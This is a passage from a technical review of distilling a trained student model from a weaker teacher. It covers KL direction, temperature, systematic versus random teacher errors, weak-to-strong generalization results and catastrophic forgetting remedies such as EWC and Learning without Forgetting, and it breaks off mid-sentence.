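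With a mixing weight of 0.4, the blended target for the green lemon is 0.72 lemon, 0.24 lime and 0.04 pear, so its top class is now correct. At 0.9, the target is 0.37 lemon, 0.54 lime and 0.09 pear, and the top class is lime again. For this teacher, the top class changes at a weight of about 0.77. If the teacher were more confident in its mistake, the change would come at a weight closer to one half.

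Roth and colleagues searched mixing weights of 0.05, 0.1, 0.25 and 0.5 for their runs with true labels, so the labels always had at least half the weight in the loss. The success rate still stayed only slightly above 40%. If students lost accuracy only because the teacher's targets ranked the wrong class first for some training images, these mixtures should have done much better. Much of the drop in accuracy therefore seems to have another source, though this is an inference that Roth and colleagues did not test.

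The inference has some weak points. Roth and colleagues put the student's distribution first in the KL divergence, so the blend is not exact for their loss. At a temperature of 1, the best compromise for that version gives a looser guarantee. With a mixing weight of 0.25, the true class remains the most probable unless the teacher rates a wrong class about 400 times as probable as the true one. At 0.5 the ratio is only about 7, and confident mistakes will often exceed it. The 40% covers stronger teachers as well as weaker ones, and all these runs trained on a tenth of ImageNet, which may have done harm by itself.

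The inference is more plausible because both groups counted flips on validation images, while distillation uses training images. Classifiers are normally more accurate on images they have trained on, and the teachers had also trained on ImageNet, so a smaller share of their targets would have ranked the wrong class first than their validation accuracy suggests. Even plain distillation, which uses no labels, may have given the students relatively few such targets.

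An experiment by Stanton and colleagues is consistent with this. They distilled an ensemble into untrained students, using either the ensemble's own training images or a separate, unseen set. Students trained on the ensemble's own images were more accurate but agreed with the ensemble less than those trained on the unseen set. A likely reason is that a teacher's outputs on familiar images are close to the true labels, while its outputs on new images reflect how it generalises, including its errors. If so, distilling from a weaker teacher on new images would harm the student more than doing so on ImageNet's training set did.

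A correct target can also harm the student without changing any of its answers on the training images. Suppose the student assigns "lemon" a probability of 0.95 for a photograph of a green lemon, and the blended target assigns it 0.72. Both rank lemon first, but the gradient on the lemon logit is +0.23, so the update lowers that logit. If the same update lowers the lemon logit enough on a new photograph where lemon was barely ahead of lime, the student's answer changes to lime. Whether this happens depends on how the student generalises from the teacher's outputs and on how much its predictions for the two photographs depend on the same weights.

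### Temperature and the direction of the KL divergence

Temperature never changes the order of the teacher's probabilities, so a wrong top answer stays on top. A high temperature also passes more of the teacher's noise to the student. In the high-temperature limit, the student matches the teacher's logits directly, and the logits of very unlikely classes count as much as the others. Hinton and colleagues warn that these logits may be very noisy because the teacher's training hardly constrained them. Most of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are very unlikely for any given photograph.

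A high temperature also weakens the protection that true labels give. With the usual factor of $T^2$ in the matching loss, a calculation from the gradients shows that the true class is guaranteed to remain the top prediction only when the mixing weight is below $1/(1+T)$. This limit is one half at $T=1$ and one fifth at $T=4$.

The matching loss given earlier is a forward KL divergence, which puts the teacher's distribution first. It heavily penalises a student for giving almost no probability to an output that is plausible under the teacher's distribution, so the student spreads its probability over all the outputs the teacher does. Reverse KL puts the student's distribution first and penalises the student for giving probability to outputs that are nearly impossible under the teacher's. A student that can't match the whole distribution therefore tends to concentrate on the teacher's most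 probable answers. Yao and colleagues argue that this makes reverse KL safer with a weak teacher, whose small probabilities are unreliable.

Both versions have the same minimum, so a student that could match its teacher exactly would end in the same place. They differ in how they get there. The gradient of reverse KL at a temperature of 1 is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_i} = p_i\left(\log\frac{p_i}{q_i} - \mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)\right)$$

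For the student that gave the green lemon 0.70, the reverse KL gradient is +0.33 for lemon and −0.29 for lime, similar to the forward gradient. If the student had instead given lemon 0.98 and each of the others 0.01, the forward gradient for lemon would be 0.68 and the reverse gradient only 0.09. Reverse KL is slow to change anything the student is confident about, so it delays both the loss of confident correct answers and the correction of confident mistakes.

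At a temperature of 0.1, a student puts nearly all of its probability on one class, and the reverse gradient almost vanishes whatever the teacher's answer. This may explain why that temperature limited both losses and gains in the experiments by Roth and colleagues.

Yao and colleagues compared forward and reverse KL using GPT-2 models of four sizes. The students learned to predict which of two replies people would prefer, using 4,000 examples labelled by a smaller model. One dataset covered preferences for harmlessness and the other for helpfulness. Reverse KL gave the more accurate student in all 12 settings. With reverse losses, the student equalled or beat its supervisor in 10 of the 12.

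Their explanation does not fit this experiment very well, because with only two possible answers there is no long list of unlikely classes for the student to ignore. The slower change to confident answers may explain the result better, since it also applies with two classes. Yao and colleagues also caution that reverse KL could amplify extreme noise in a weak supervisor's labels.

They prove a further guarantee for reverse KL, under strong assumptions. If training adjusts only the last layer of the student, and some setting of that layer would give the true probabilities, then

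$$\mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{student}) \le \mathrm{KL}(\text{truth}\,\|\,\text{teacher}) - \mathrm{KL}(\text{student}\,\|\,\text{teacher})$$

The student beats its teacher by at least the amount they disagree. This inequality compares the student only with its teacher, so a student that was already far ahead can satisfy it and still be worse than it was before training.

There is little evidence on which direction of KL works better for students that are already trained. Roth and colleagues found that reverse KL did better than a cross-entropy loss they describe as similar to Hinton's. If that loss used the teacher's distribution as its target, as Hinton's does, it was equivalent to forward KL, and the result favours reverse KL for trained students too. But reverse KL did not prevent drops in performance, since all the drops on full ImageNet came from runs that used it.

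### Stopping before the student matches the teacher

A perfect match would give the student the teacher's accuracy, so stopping earlier might leave it more accurate. Predictions halfway between the two models' can even be more accurate than either model's own. Jain and colleagues found this in all 11 of their model pairs when they averaged the two models' probabilities. ViT-S and ViT-T together scored 79.69%, which is 0.85 points above ViT-S alone. On the green lemon, the average of the student's first distribution and the teacher's is 0.5 lemon, 0.4 lime and 0.1 pear, so it keeps the more confident model's answer, which is correct.

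A student whose probabilities moved in a straight line towards its teacher's on every image would therefore improve at first and get worse later. Real students do not move in a straight line, because changing the weights to fit one set of images also changes the outputs on all other images, by different amounts and sometimes in different directions.

Yao and colleagues followed Burns and colleagues in training for a single epoch to reduce overfitting, but their students had not yet learned the task and so had little skill at it to lose. The closest evidence for trained students is Roth and colleagues' search over learning rates. Over a fixed 20 epochs, a lower learning rate generally keeps a student closer to where it started, much as stopping early would, but even the lowest rate in that search gave a negative average transfer delta. Testing early stopping directly would require measuring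 the student after every epoch, and also within the first epoch if the first few hundred updates do most of the damage.

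## Which of the teacher's errors the student learns

Wherever the student and teacher differ on a training input, the gradient pushes the student towards the teacher's answer, even when that answer is wrong. On new inputs, the student repeats some of the teacher's errors and corrects others, depending mainly on whether the errors follow a pattern it can learn.

### Scattered errors and systematic errors

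Suppose an app has to recognise ten kinds of fruit, and someone replaces 30% of the training labels with labels drawn at random from the ten. Of every 100 photographs of lemons, 70 keep their label and 30 get a random one, which will be "lemon" about three times. About 73 photographs are then labelled "lemon", and about three are labelled as each of the other nine fruits. The photographs contain no sign of which labels were changed, so the student does best by giving every lemon a probability of 0.73 for "lemon" and 0.03 for each other fruit. Although only 73% of the labels were correct, the student will answer "lemon" for every new lemon, just with less confidence.

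Now suppose the teacher calls every green lemon a lime, and 27% of the lemons are green. Its labels on lemons are again 73% accurate, but a student that can see colour can now fit them perfectly by learning that yellow fruits are lemons and green ones are limes. It will then call every new green lemon a lime. More photographs would not help, because the teacher's labels on them would reinforce the same rule.

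The same teacher would do less harm if the student saw the photographs in black and white. The student could still recognise a lemon by its shape, but it couldn't tell green from yellow. It would find that the teacher labels lemon-shaped fruits "lemon" 73% of the time, and it would answer "lemon" for all of them. So whether an error averages out depends on the student as well as the teacher.

### A trained teacher makes the same mistakes every time

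A teacher that is itself a model is a fixed function of the input, so it gives certain inputs the wrong label every time. Much of the theory of learning from bad labels treats the errors as noise, and Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024) point out in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that this does not describe such a teacher.

One example is a teacher that judges whether a text is positive or negative by two rules: "incredible" means positive and "horrible" means negative. A student that only counts words can reach zero loss by putting a large weight on those two words and none on any other, and it then repeats all the teacher's errors. A student trained on the same labels, but using a pretrained language model's representation of each sentence, does better than the rules.

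With enough capacity and training time, a student can fit any fixed teacher function, including its errors. Burns and colleagues note that unlimited data should therefore lead to perfect imitation and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of zero.

Soft targets also pass on the teacher's confidence. If the teacher gives green lemons a probability of 0.9 for "lime", the student learns to give that wrong answer the same probability. This can happen even when the teacher is well calibrated on average. If most green fruits in the data are limes, the teacher may well be right nine times out of ten when it gives "lime" a probability of 0.9.

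### The first large test on language models

Burns and colleagues ran the first large test of weak teachers on language models in 2023. The experiment is dated, since its strongest student was the original GPT-4, but later experiments still follow its design. For each task, they trained a small model on the true labels for half of the data, had it label the other half, and trained a larger model on those labels. All the models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest.

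The students were trained on 22 language benchmarks converted into questions with two possible answers, on chess puzzles, and on predicting which of two ChatGPT replies people preferred. On the benchmarks, students had a PGR above 0.2 even with very weak teachers, and the largest students often exceeded 0.5. On chess, the PGR was near zero with the weakest teachers but could exceed 0.4 when teacher and student were close in size. On reply preferences, it was usually about 0.1. Students therefore corrected some of their teachers' errors almost everywhere, though some chess students with much weaker teachers ended up less accurate than before they trained on the puzzles.

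A smaller experiment gave similar results on images. AlexNet, an early image classifier with 56.6% accuracy on ImageNet, labeled the images used to train a new final layer on a much better pretrained network. The student reached 64.2%, compared with 74.9% when it trained on true labels.

When teacher and student were close in size, the student's accuracy usually rose throughout training. When they were far apart, it often rose at first, then began to fall well before the end of the first epoch as the student came to imitate the teacher's errors. The student had not yet seen any example twice, so it must have been learning those errors as a pattern rather than memorising individual labels.

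Burns and colleagues compared each student at its best point in training with the same student at the end. PGR was higher at the best point by about 0.05 on reply preferences and 0.15 on the language benchmarks. These differences measure the damage from further training, but they may be slightly too high because the best of many noisy measurements is partly luck. Picking the best point also required true test labels, so it isn't a usable remedy. A stopping rule that used only the teacher's labels still fell about 0.10 short of the best point on the language benchmarks.

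They also measured agreement, the share of test inputs on which the student and teacher give the same answer. Agreement was often noticeably higher than the teacher's accuracy, which is possible only if the student repeats some of the teacher's errors. Suppose the teacher is right on 70% of inputs and the student agrees with it on 80%. They can agree on the right answer for at most 70% of inputs, so the student must repeat the teacher's error on at least 10% of inputs, or a third of those the teacher gets wrong.

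The student can repeat a teacher's error without having copied it, because some questions mislead both models, and two wrong models always agree on a two-way question. But one experiment suggests that a large share of the repeated errors were copied. It added a loss term that rewards the student for confidence in its own answers, even where they contradict the teacher's. The student then agreed with the teacher less often, mostly on inputs that the teacher got wrong. On the language benchmarks, with the smallest teacher and the largest student, the median PGR rose from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

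Larger students repeated fewer of their teachers' errors than smaller students did, although they had more capacity to fit those errors. Burns and colleagues suggest that a smaller model's errors may be hard for a pretrained model to learn, at least from limited data. They also warn against relying on this, because future models may be very good at predicting what people would say, mistakes included, and human errors would then be easy for them to copy.

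### Simulated errors

To test how much the kind of error matters, Burns and colleagues replaced the teachers with artificial ones. In one experiment, they trained linear classifiers on the features that a language model computes internally for science questions. The teachers used only some of the features, while the student used all of them and so could reproduce any teacher exactly. The student did little better than its teacher. When they instead trained the student on true labels, with enough flipped at random to match the teacher's accuracy, it was far more accurate than those labels.

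They then combined the two kinds of error by randomly flipping some of the labels from a teacher with 300 features. The student's final accuracy was close to the teacher's accuracy before the flips. The student had averaged out the random errors and kept the systematic ones.

They also simulated errors on the language benchmarks, matching the error rate of a real teacher. If the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, students learned the errors much faster than they learned a real teacher's errors. If the wrong labels were random, accuracy often improved throughout training. The PGR varied widely between sets of labels with equal accuracy. Something similar could explain why, in the ImageNet experiments, CoaT-lite-mini harmed every student more than the almost equally accurate ResMLP-36 did.

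In the most extreme case, a sentence added to every question gave the teacher's verdict, so the student could imitate the teacher just by reading it. The average performance gap recovered (PGR) fell to 0.002, from about 0.2 on the original tasks. The confidence term no longer helped much, and the average PGR with it was 0.046, down from about 0.8.

### Wrong solutions in mathematics

A student that writes out solutions can copy faulty reasoning as well as wrong answers. Shi, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?*, studied this with Meta's Llama 3 language models. The 8-billion-parameter model wrote solutions to grade-school math problems from the GSM8K benchmark, and the 70-billion-parameter model trained on them. The student reached 75.20% accuracy, with a performance gap recovered (PGR) of only 0.07, which means it closed 7% of the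 gap between the teacher and a 70-billion-parameter model trained on correct solutions.

They then had the teacher answer each question ten times and kept only the questions on which enough of its answers agreed. Training on these raised the student's accuracy to 80.28% and its PGR to 0.99. The PGR makes the improvement look larger than it was, because these figures imply a gap of only about 5.6 percentage points between the teacher and the ceiling. Still, the student did better with fewer examples, which suggests that the wrong solutions had lowered its accuracy.

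Strictly filtering out doubtful labels, however, removes many of the hard questions, because a weak teacher is most consistent on easy ones. As Shi and colleagues tightened the filter, the average difficulty of the remaining questions fell from 3.48 to 2.66 on a five-level scale, and the share of questions on counting and probability fell from 10.79% to 4.31%. The remaining labels became steadily more accurate, but beyond a certain point the student got worse.

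A second step recovered hard questions that filtering had dropped. The newly trained student answered the dropped questions, and only the answers on which it was consistent were kept. The original 70-billion-parameter model was then trained again on the filtered set and these new answers together. Accuracy rose to 81.50%, a PGR of 1.21. A PGR above 1 means that the student did better than the same model trained on correct solutions, but here the margin is about 15 of the 1,319 test questions, which could be chance. Keeping all the new answers lowered accuracy at three of the four filter settings tested and did not raise it at the fourth. With a pair of DeepSeek models, the PGR rose from 0.51 to 0.83 after filtering and to 0.90 after the second step.

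Burns and colleagues had less success with a similar idea. They kept only the 5% to 20% of labels in each class on which the teacher was most confident. This helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% or 80% accurate. Filtering so heavily may have removed too many useful examples. Filters of this kind are least useful against systematic errors, because if a teacher makes the same mistake ten times out of ten, its answers look perfectly consistent.

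### What a student needs in order to correct its teacher

Several groups have proved that a student can correct its teacher's errors, but each proof requires assumptions about those errors. Lang and colleagues assume that inputs the teacher labels wrongly have many neighbours it labels correctly, such as paraphrases of the same text. They also assume that the student usually gives neighbours the same answer. A student that copies a wrong label therefore also gets many of that input's neighbours wrong, which raises its training loss.

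In the form that Shi and colleagues quote, and for a student that always gives neighbours the same answer, the result is

$$\text{err}_{\text{student}} \le d + \varepsilon\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the teacher's error rate, which must be below one half in every class. The share of inputs on which the student disagrees with the teacher's labels is $d$, and $c$ measures how well the correctly and incorrectly labelled inputs are mixed. If a sizeable group makes up a share $u$ of the correctly labelled inputs, its neighbours must include at least a share $cu$ of the incorrectly labelled inputs.

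Suppose the teacher is wrong on 20% of inputs and $c$ is 0.6. The theorem then guarantees that the student beats its teacher if it disagrees with the teacher's labels on fewer than 18% of inputs and its own error rate is at most 29%. If the teacher mislabels every green lemon, the neighbours of a mislabelled photograph are mostly mislabelled too. If the student can see colour, $c$ is then close to zero and the theorem guarantees almost nothing.

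Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman (2025), in *Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, object that this account explains correction only by the student's failure to fit the wrong labels, while large networks often fit wrong labels and still do well on new inputs. They instead explain correction by the features each model learned in pretraining. The student copies an error if it falls in a region that the student's main features cover and the teacher's do not. Errors outside the student's main features don't spread to new inputs, however closely the student fits them in training. The overlap between the two models' features can be computed without labels, and it tracked student performance well in tests with 150 small transformers and 52 language models.

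Li and Cai make the dependence on the student exact for a simple case, in which a linear student learns from squared errors. They split the teacher's error into a part $I$ that the student can represent and a part $O$ that it can't:

$$\text{err}_{\text{teacher}} = I + O \qquad\qquad \text{err}_{\text{student}} = I + A$$

$A$ is the error that the student would have even with true labels. The student inherits all of $I$ and none of $O$, so it beats the teacher only if $O$ is larger than $A$. Suppose $A$ is 2. A teacher with $I=1$ and $O=4$ has an error of 5, and its student has an error of 3. If instead $I=4$ and $O=1$, the teacher's error is still 5 but the student's is 6. Li and Cai also prove that, in general, one cannot tell from unlabelled data which case applies. Their experiments use only synthetic data, but *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, a 2025 paper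 they cite, reports a related pattern in language models. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks, the student's gains depended on how far the two models' knowledge was complementary as well as on their accuracy.

Moniri and Hassani (2025) prove in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* that a student can also make up for a teacher trained with too little regularisation (a penalty that discourages a model from fitting its data too closely). This helps if the teacher's errors come from noise in its own training data.

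Collecting more labels does not always help with systematic errors. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025), in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, consider misleading cues, such as a pasture in the background of most photographs of cows. In their model, if unusual cases, such as cows in a desert, make up the same share of the teacher's training data as of the data it labels for the student, the student always beats the teacher given enough labels. If the shares differ, the student can fail to beat the teacher even with unlimited labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) shows that when the student's starting model and the teacher's labels are both biased, no mixture of the two will generally recover the truth.

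How long the student trains also affects which errors it learns. Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, study artificial data in which some inputs contain an easy clue to the label, some a hard clue and some both. The teacher can use only the easy clues. It labels inputs with both clues correctly, so the student can learn the hard clue from them and then correct the teacher on inputs that have only the hard clue. In their experiment, the teacher was 85.1% accurate. A student trained on 20,000 inputs soon became almost perfect on new ones, while still disagreeing with the teacher's wrong labels. With further training, it fitted those labels too, and its accuracy on new inputs fell.

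They prove the early success but explain the later decline only informally. Once the student gets the correctly labelled inputs right, the gradients from those inputs shrink. The gradients from the wrongly labelled inputs stay large and come to dominate the updates, and the student starts to forget what it had learned. In a test on altered images of handwritten digits, the student's advantage over its teacher first grew with the amount of data and then shrank, but the differences were mostly smaller than the variation between runs.

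A student that has finished training probably starts where this decline begins, because it already gets most of the correctly labelled inputs right. The theory does not cover this case directly, because Oh and colleagues trained their students from random weights.

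## How training on the teacher's outputs causes catastrophic forgetting

Interference, in which a student loses an answer that the teacher did not contradict, is a much older problem than distillation. Researchers using neural networks to model human memory encountered it in the 1980s.

### The discovery of catastrophic forgetting

In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on the 17 sums of two single digits that include a 1. Once it knew them all, they trained it on the 17 sums that include a 2. *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999) reviews the results. Within one to five trials on the new sums, the share of old sums the network got right fell from 100% to 20%. Five trials later it was 1%, and by the fifteenth trial the network got none of them right. The new sums did not contradict the old ones. In the first trials, the network even got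 worse at 1+2 and 2+1, which were in both sets.

Researchers had expected new training to disrupt some of what a network had already learned, but much less than it did. According to van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, Geoffrey Hinton and co-workers suggested in 1986 that the many small weight changes made for a new task would mostly cancel out in their effect on old ones. In a 1959 psychology experiment, volunteers learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives (such as "dax" with "regal"), then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. Their memory of the first list faded gradually, but when McCloskey and Cohen ran a version of the experiment on a network, it lost the first list abruptly.

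French traces catastrophic forgetting to the shared weights that let a network generalise. What the network learns about one input carries over to others, which can damage old answers as well as improve new ones. Many early remedies reduced forgetting by making the network's internal representations of different inputs overlap less, but the networks then tended to generalise less well.

The same network can learn both tasks if their examples are mixed during training, as van de Ven and colleagues point out, so a lack of capacity does not cause the forgetting. The problem also persists in modern networks. In *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016), Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues trained a network on ten Atari games, switching between them. With ordinary training, the network never learned to play more than one game, and its total score stayed below 1 on a scale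 where 10 meant playing all ten at least as well as a human.

### How an update for one input changes the answer to another

Suppose a training step uses only input A. It changes the weights by $-\eta\, g_A$, where $g_A$ is the gradient of the loss on A and $\eta$ is the learning rate. If the step is small, the loss on another input B changes by about

$$\Delta L_B \approx -\eta\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

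The dot product $g_A \cdot g_B$ multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. Learning A also helps with B if the product is positive, and makes B worse if it is negative. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) defines the positive case as transfer and the negative case as interference.

A very small student shows how training on the teacher's outputs can make a model lose a correct answer. The student classifies a fruit as a lime or not a lime using three features, each present or absent: green skin, pointed ends and a hollow around the stalk. The score $z$ is the sum of the weights of the features present, and the probability of "lime" is $1/(1+e^{-z})$. The starting weights are 1.0 for green skin, −2.0 for pointed ends and −1.2 for the hollow.

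A lime's only feature is green skin, so its score is 1.0 and its probability is 0.73. A green lemon also has pointed ends, which lower its score to −1.0 and its probability to 0.27. A green apple has green skin and a hollow, so its score is −0.2 and its probability is 0.45. The student is right about all three fruits, though only narrowly about the apple.

The weaker teacher mistakenly gives green lemons a 0.9 probability of being limes. It is right about apples, but the photographs used for distillation contain no apples. For a green lemon, the gradient of the matching loss with respect to the score is the student's probability minus the teacher's, or −0.63. The gradient is also −0.63 for the weights on green skin and pointed ends, and it is zero for the weight on the hollow. With a learning rate of 0.5, the first step raises the weights on green skin and pointed ends by 0.32 each.

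| Probability of "lime" | Green lemon | Green apple |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 0.27 | 0.45 |
| After one step | 0.41 | 0.53 |
| After two steps | 0.53 | 0.59 |

After one step, the student labels the apple a lime, although the teacher never gave it a wrong target for an apple. The teacher's target for the lemon was wrong, but the student mislabels the lemon only after the second step, because it started out more confident about the lemon than about the apple. In this example, interference causes an error before overwriting does.

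The formula predicts the rise in the apple's loss fairly well. The gradient of that loss, measured against the apple's true label, is 0.45 for both the green-skin weight and the hollow weight. Only the green-skin weight affects the loss on both fruits, so the dot product is −0.63 × 0.45, or −0.28. This gives a predicted rise of 0.14, and the actual rise is 0.15.

Suppose instead that the same step had included the apple, with a target of 0.2 from the teacher. The apple's gradient would have pushed the weight on green skin back down, and the student's probability of "lime" for the apple would have ended at 0.47, low enough to still classify it correctly. Correct targets from the teacher can therefore preserve the student's old answers, but only for inputs that resemble something in the training data.

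An update can also do damage on inputs far from the example that caused it. *Distal Interference* (2024) identifies this as one mechanism behind catastrophic forgetting, and finds it worst when two distant inputs have strongly overlapping representations. Earlier learning seems to give some protection. French describes experiments in which a network was first trained on a random sample from a highly regular domain, and catastrophic interference then disappeared from later learning. New examples resembled what the network had already learned. This may be one reason why the ImageNet students lost only about a point of accuracy, while the adding network lost everything.

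*Continual Learning through Control Minimization* (2026) follows the combined loss on an old task A and a new task B while a network trains only on B. Up to a constant that sets the speed of training,

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,(L_A + L_B) = -\lVert g_B \rVert^2 \;-\; g_A \cdot g_B$$

The $-\lVert g_B \rVert^2$ term is progress on the new task, B. The other term damages performance on A when the gradients conflict. Early in training, progress outweighs the damage and the combined loss falls quickly. As the network learns B, the progress term shrinks with the square of $\lVert g_B \rVert$ while the damage shrinks only in proportion to it, so the damage eventually exceeds the progress. Long training on a teacher's outputs could follow the same course, with the student learning most of what it usefully can early on and the damage continuing after that.

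### The same inputs with new targets

In the standard continual-learning problem, a network learns one task, loses access to that task's data, and then has to learn another. Distillation from a weaker teacher is similar in that the matching loss compares the student's current outputs with the teacher's, not with the student's own earlier answers. Those answers exist only in the starting weights, so a training step that destroys one of them adds nothing to the loss unless the teacher's targets happen to support that answer.

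Both problems therefore involve a trade-off that researchers call the stability–plasticity dilemma, in which making a network quicker to learn new things also makes it quicker to forget old ones.

Roth and colleagues note that their students receive no stream of new data, only new signals from the teacher about the same images. This should make interference milder than in continual learning, where the inputs change. Even when the teacher is the weaker model, most of its targets on those images are correct, and each correct target helps the student keep an answer it had already learned.

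Training on the same inputs with new targets can also produce contradictions. If the student has learned to label a photograph "lemon" and the teacher labels it "lime", the student can't match both labels, even if the old and new examples are mixed. McCloskey and Cohen's adding network didn't have this problem, and it would have learned every sum if they had mixed the two sets.

Their syllable experiment falls between these two cases. Each syllable had a different adjective in each list, but an extra input marked which list was in use, and the network learned both lists without trouble when it trained on them together. The network could therefore have kept the old pairs, so losing them was interference. Without the marker, the new adjective would have had to replace the old one. A student faces the same conflict when its teacher mislabels a photograph.

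Catastrophic forgetting therefore explains interference but not overwriting. Overwriting happens when training works as designed and the student adopts a wrong target, and it does not require shared weights. A lookup table with one entry per photograph would also lose its right answer for the green lemon, but its entry for the apple would not change.

### What the continual-learning remedies become

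Much of continual learning consists of ways to put old knowledge back into training, such as penalising changes to the weights. A trained student sits near a minimum of its old loss, where the gradients of its old examples roughly cancel. A small change to the weights may therefore harm some old answers and help others, with little net effect. The average damage grows with the square of the size of the change, and much faster for some weights than for others.

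Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced, uses this to decide which weights to protect:

$$L(\theta) = L_{\text{new}}(\theta) + \sum_i \frac{\lambda}{2}\, F_i\, (\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the value of weight $i$ after the old task, and $\lambda$ sets how much the old task matters relative to the new one. $F_i$ is the weight's Fisher information. Near a minimum, it equals the second derivative of the old loss, so it measures how sharply that loss rises when the weight moves. The penalty pulls each weight back toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights the old task depends on more.

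*Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* tested elastic weight consolidation (EWC) on images of handwritten digits, with the pixels shuffled in a different fixed order for each task. With ordinary training, the network forgot the first task as it learned the second. Penalizing changes to all weights equally preserved more of the first task but kept the network from learning the second properly. With EWC, the network learned the second task well without forgetting the first. Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025), in a replication with the same title, also found that EWC caused much less forgetting than ordinary training, though the network learned new tasks slightly less well.

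Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) probably helps less when a trained student copies a weaker teacher, because it works best when the new task can use weights that the old task does not need. Kirkpatrick and colleagues found that tasks with very different pixel shuffles relied on largely separate weights in the early layers, while nearly identical tasks relied on the same weights throughout the network. Matching a teacher's outputs for the same photographs and classes is nearly identical to the old task. Learning the teacher's corrections is therefore likely to require changing the same weights that produce the student's correct answers.

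The effect of EWC also depends on which examples are used to compute $F$. In the three-feature student, if $F$ is computed from green apples alone, it is zero for the weight on pointed ends. The student can still learn to label green lemons as limes by changing only that weight, so EWC would prevent interference but allow overwriting. Including green lemons when computing $F$ would make EWC resist that change too. But it would also resist useful corrections, because $F$ contains no information about whether an old answer was right.

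Weight averaging is less selective than penalties such as EWC, since it holds every weight back equally. Roth and colleagues chose it because earlier work had found it more effective for adapting trained models. Of the three averaging rates they tried, the slowest worked best. It let them train the fast copy of the student at a learning rate of 0.01, a hundred times the best rate for plain distillation, and still get a positive average transfer delta with one fixed group of settings.

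Another option, described in *Mitigating Forgetting in Continual Learning with Selective Gradient Projection* (2026), is to remove from each update the part that lies along stored gradients from past tasks. The remainder is orthogonal to every stored gradient, so the loss on those tasks changes only in proportion to $\eta^2$, which is tiny when the step size $\eta$ is small.

In the lemon and apple example, projection raises the weight on green skin by 0.16 and lowers the weight on the hollow by the same amount. The apple's probability of "lime" stays at exactly 0.45. The lemon's probability of "lime" still rises, but to 0.37 instead of 0.41. Because projection removes the interference but only slows the overwriting, it could help test how much each contributes.

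Replay mixes stored old examples into the new training data. Roth and colleagues rule out such memory-based methods because the student is already training on the old images. It lacks only the old targets, which can be restored by adding the true labels to the loss or by using the student's own earlier outputs.

The second option has a history of its own. Li and Hoiem (2016), in *Learning without Forgetting*, wanted to teach a trained image classifier a new task, such as recognising scenes, without access to the images it had originally learned from. Before training, they ran the network on each new image and recorded its probabilities for the old classes. They then trained on the new labels while a distillation loss kept the old-class outputs close to the recorded ones. With $s$ for the recorded outputs and $p$ for the current ones, and leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, the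 loss amounts to

$$L = L_{\text{new}} + \lambda_o\, \mathrm{KL}(s \,\|\, p)$$

In *Learning without Forgetting*, Li and Hoiem usually set $\lambda_o$, the weight on the old-task loss, to 1 and used a temperature of 2. The new images may be poor examples of the old classes, but training the network to match its original outputs on them still constrains the weights both tasks share. Similarly, Hinton's student learned about the digit 3 from soft targets on other digits.

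Li and Hoiem report that their method kept far more of the old ability than ordinary training on the new task did, and usually also learned the new task better. Other reasonable measures of the distance between old and new outputs worked almost as well as the distillation loss.

Another group independently developed a nearly identical method but saw much larger losses from ordinary training than Li and Hoiem did, and concluded that one has to keep the original data. Li and Hoiem disagree. They attribute the difference mainly to the choice of tasks, since the other group went from small datasets to large ones and they did the reverse.

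So distillation can cause forgetting or prevent it, depending on whose outputs are the target. Li and Hoiem's method protects the network's old outputs directly, while EWC protects them approximately by penalizing changes to the weights. For small weight changes, and ignoring interactions between weights, the KL divergence between the network's old and new outputs is roughly $\tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i F_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$, which is the EWC penalty with $\lambda = 1$.

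In their setting the new task had its own output layer, so the old and new targets applied to separate probabilities. When a weaker teacher predicts the same classes as the student, both targets apply to the same probabilities and can conflict. As with true labels, the student then matches a blend of two targets, here the teacher's outputs with weight $\alpha$ and its own recorded outputs with weight $1 - \alpha$. At $\alpha = 0.5$ the blend is the average of the two models' predictions, which was more accurate than either model in all 11 pairs that Jain and colleagues tested. A student that matched this average closely on new images would gain from a weaker teacher, even though the loss doesn't measure which model is right. Data partitioning uses the same two sources but picks one for each image.

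### How well the evidence supports forgetting as the cause

Roth and colleagues attribute the drop to catastrophic forgetting, and their two remedies reduced the drop. But both remedies limit overwriting as well as interference, so limiting either one could explain the improvement.

Their runs with true labels in the loss are some evidence against interference as the main cause. Mixing old and new data is the standard way to prevent catastrophic forgetting, and Kirkpatrick and colleagues state that forgetting does not occur when the data are mixed. The students in those runs rehearsed old images with their true labels throughout, and most still failed to gain from most teachers. The rehearsal was incomplete, however, because the students had learned from all of ImageNet and the runs used only a tenth of it.

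Another of their experiments suggests the opposite. They applied data partitioning with three teachers at once, taking each image's target from whichever of four models (the teachers and the frozen student) gave the true class the highest probability. By that measure, the targets were at least as good as with any one teacher. Yet XCiT gained 0.91 points, compared with 0.93 from its best single teacher, and PiT-B gained 0.77, compared with 0.86. Only Twins did slightly better with three teachers, gaining 0.30 points compared with 0.26.

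Roth and colleagues suggest that too few images were left for the students to rehearse their old answers. If so, rehearsal gives a student protection that better targets alone do not, which would be a sign of interference. But the differences are small, and the cause may instead be that a mixture of targets from four models is harder to learn.

A more direct test would take the answers a student loses and split them by whether the teacher had them right. The simplified formula for the transfer delta, $a\,P - b\,N$, left out the inputs on which both models were right (a share $R$) or both were wrong (a share $W$). With those included, it becomes

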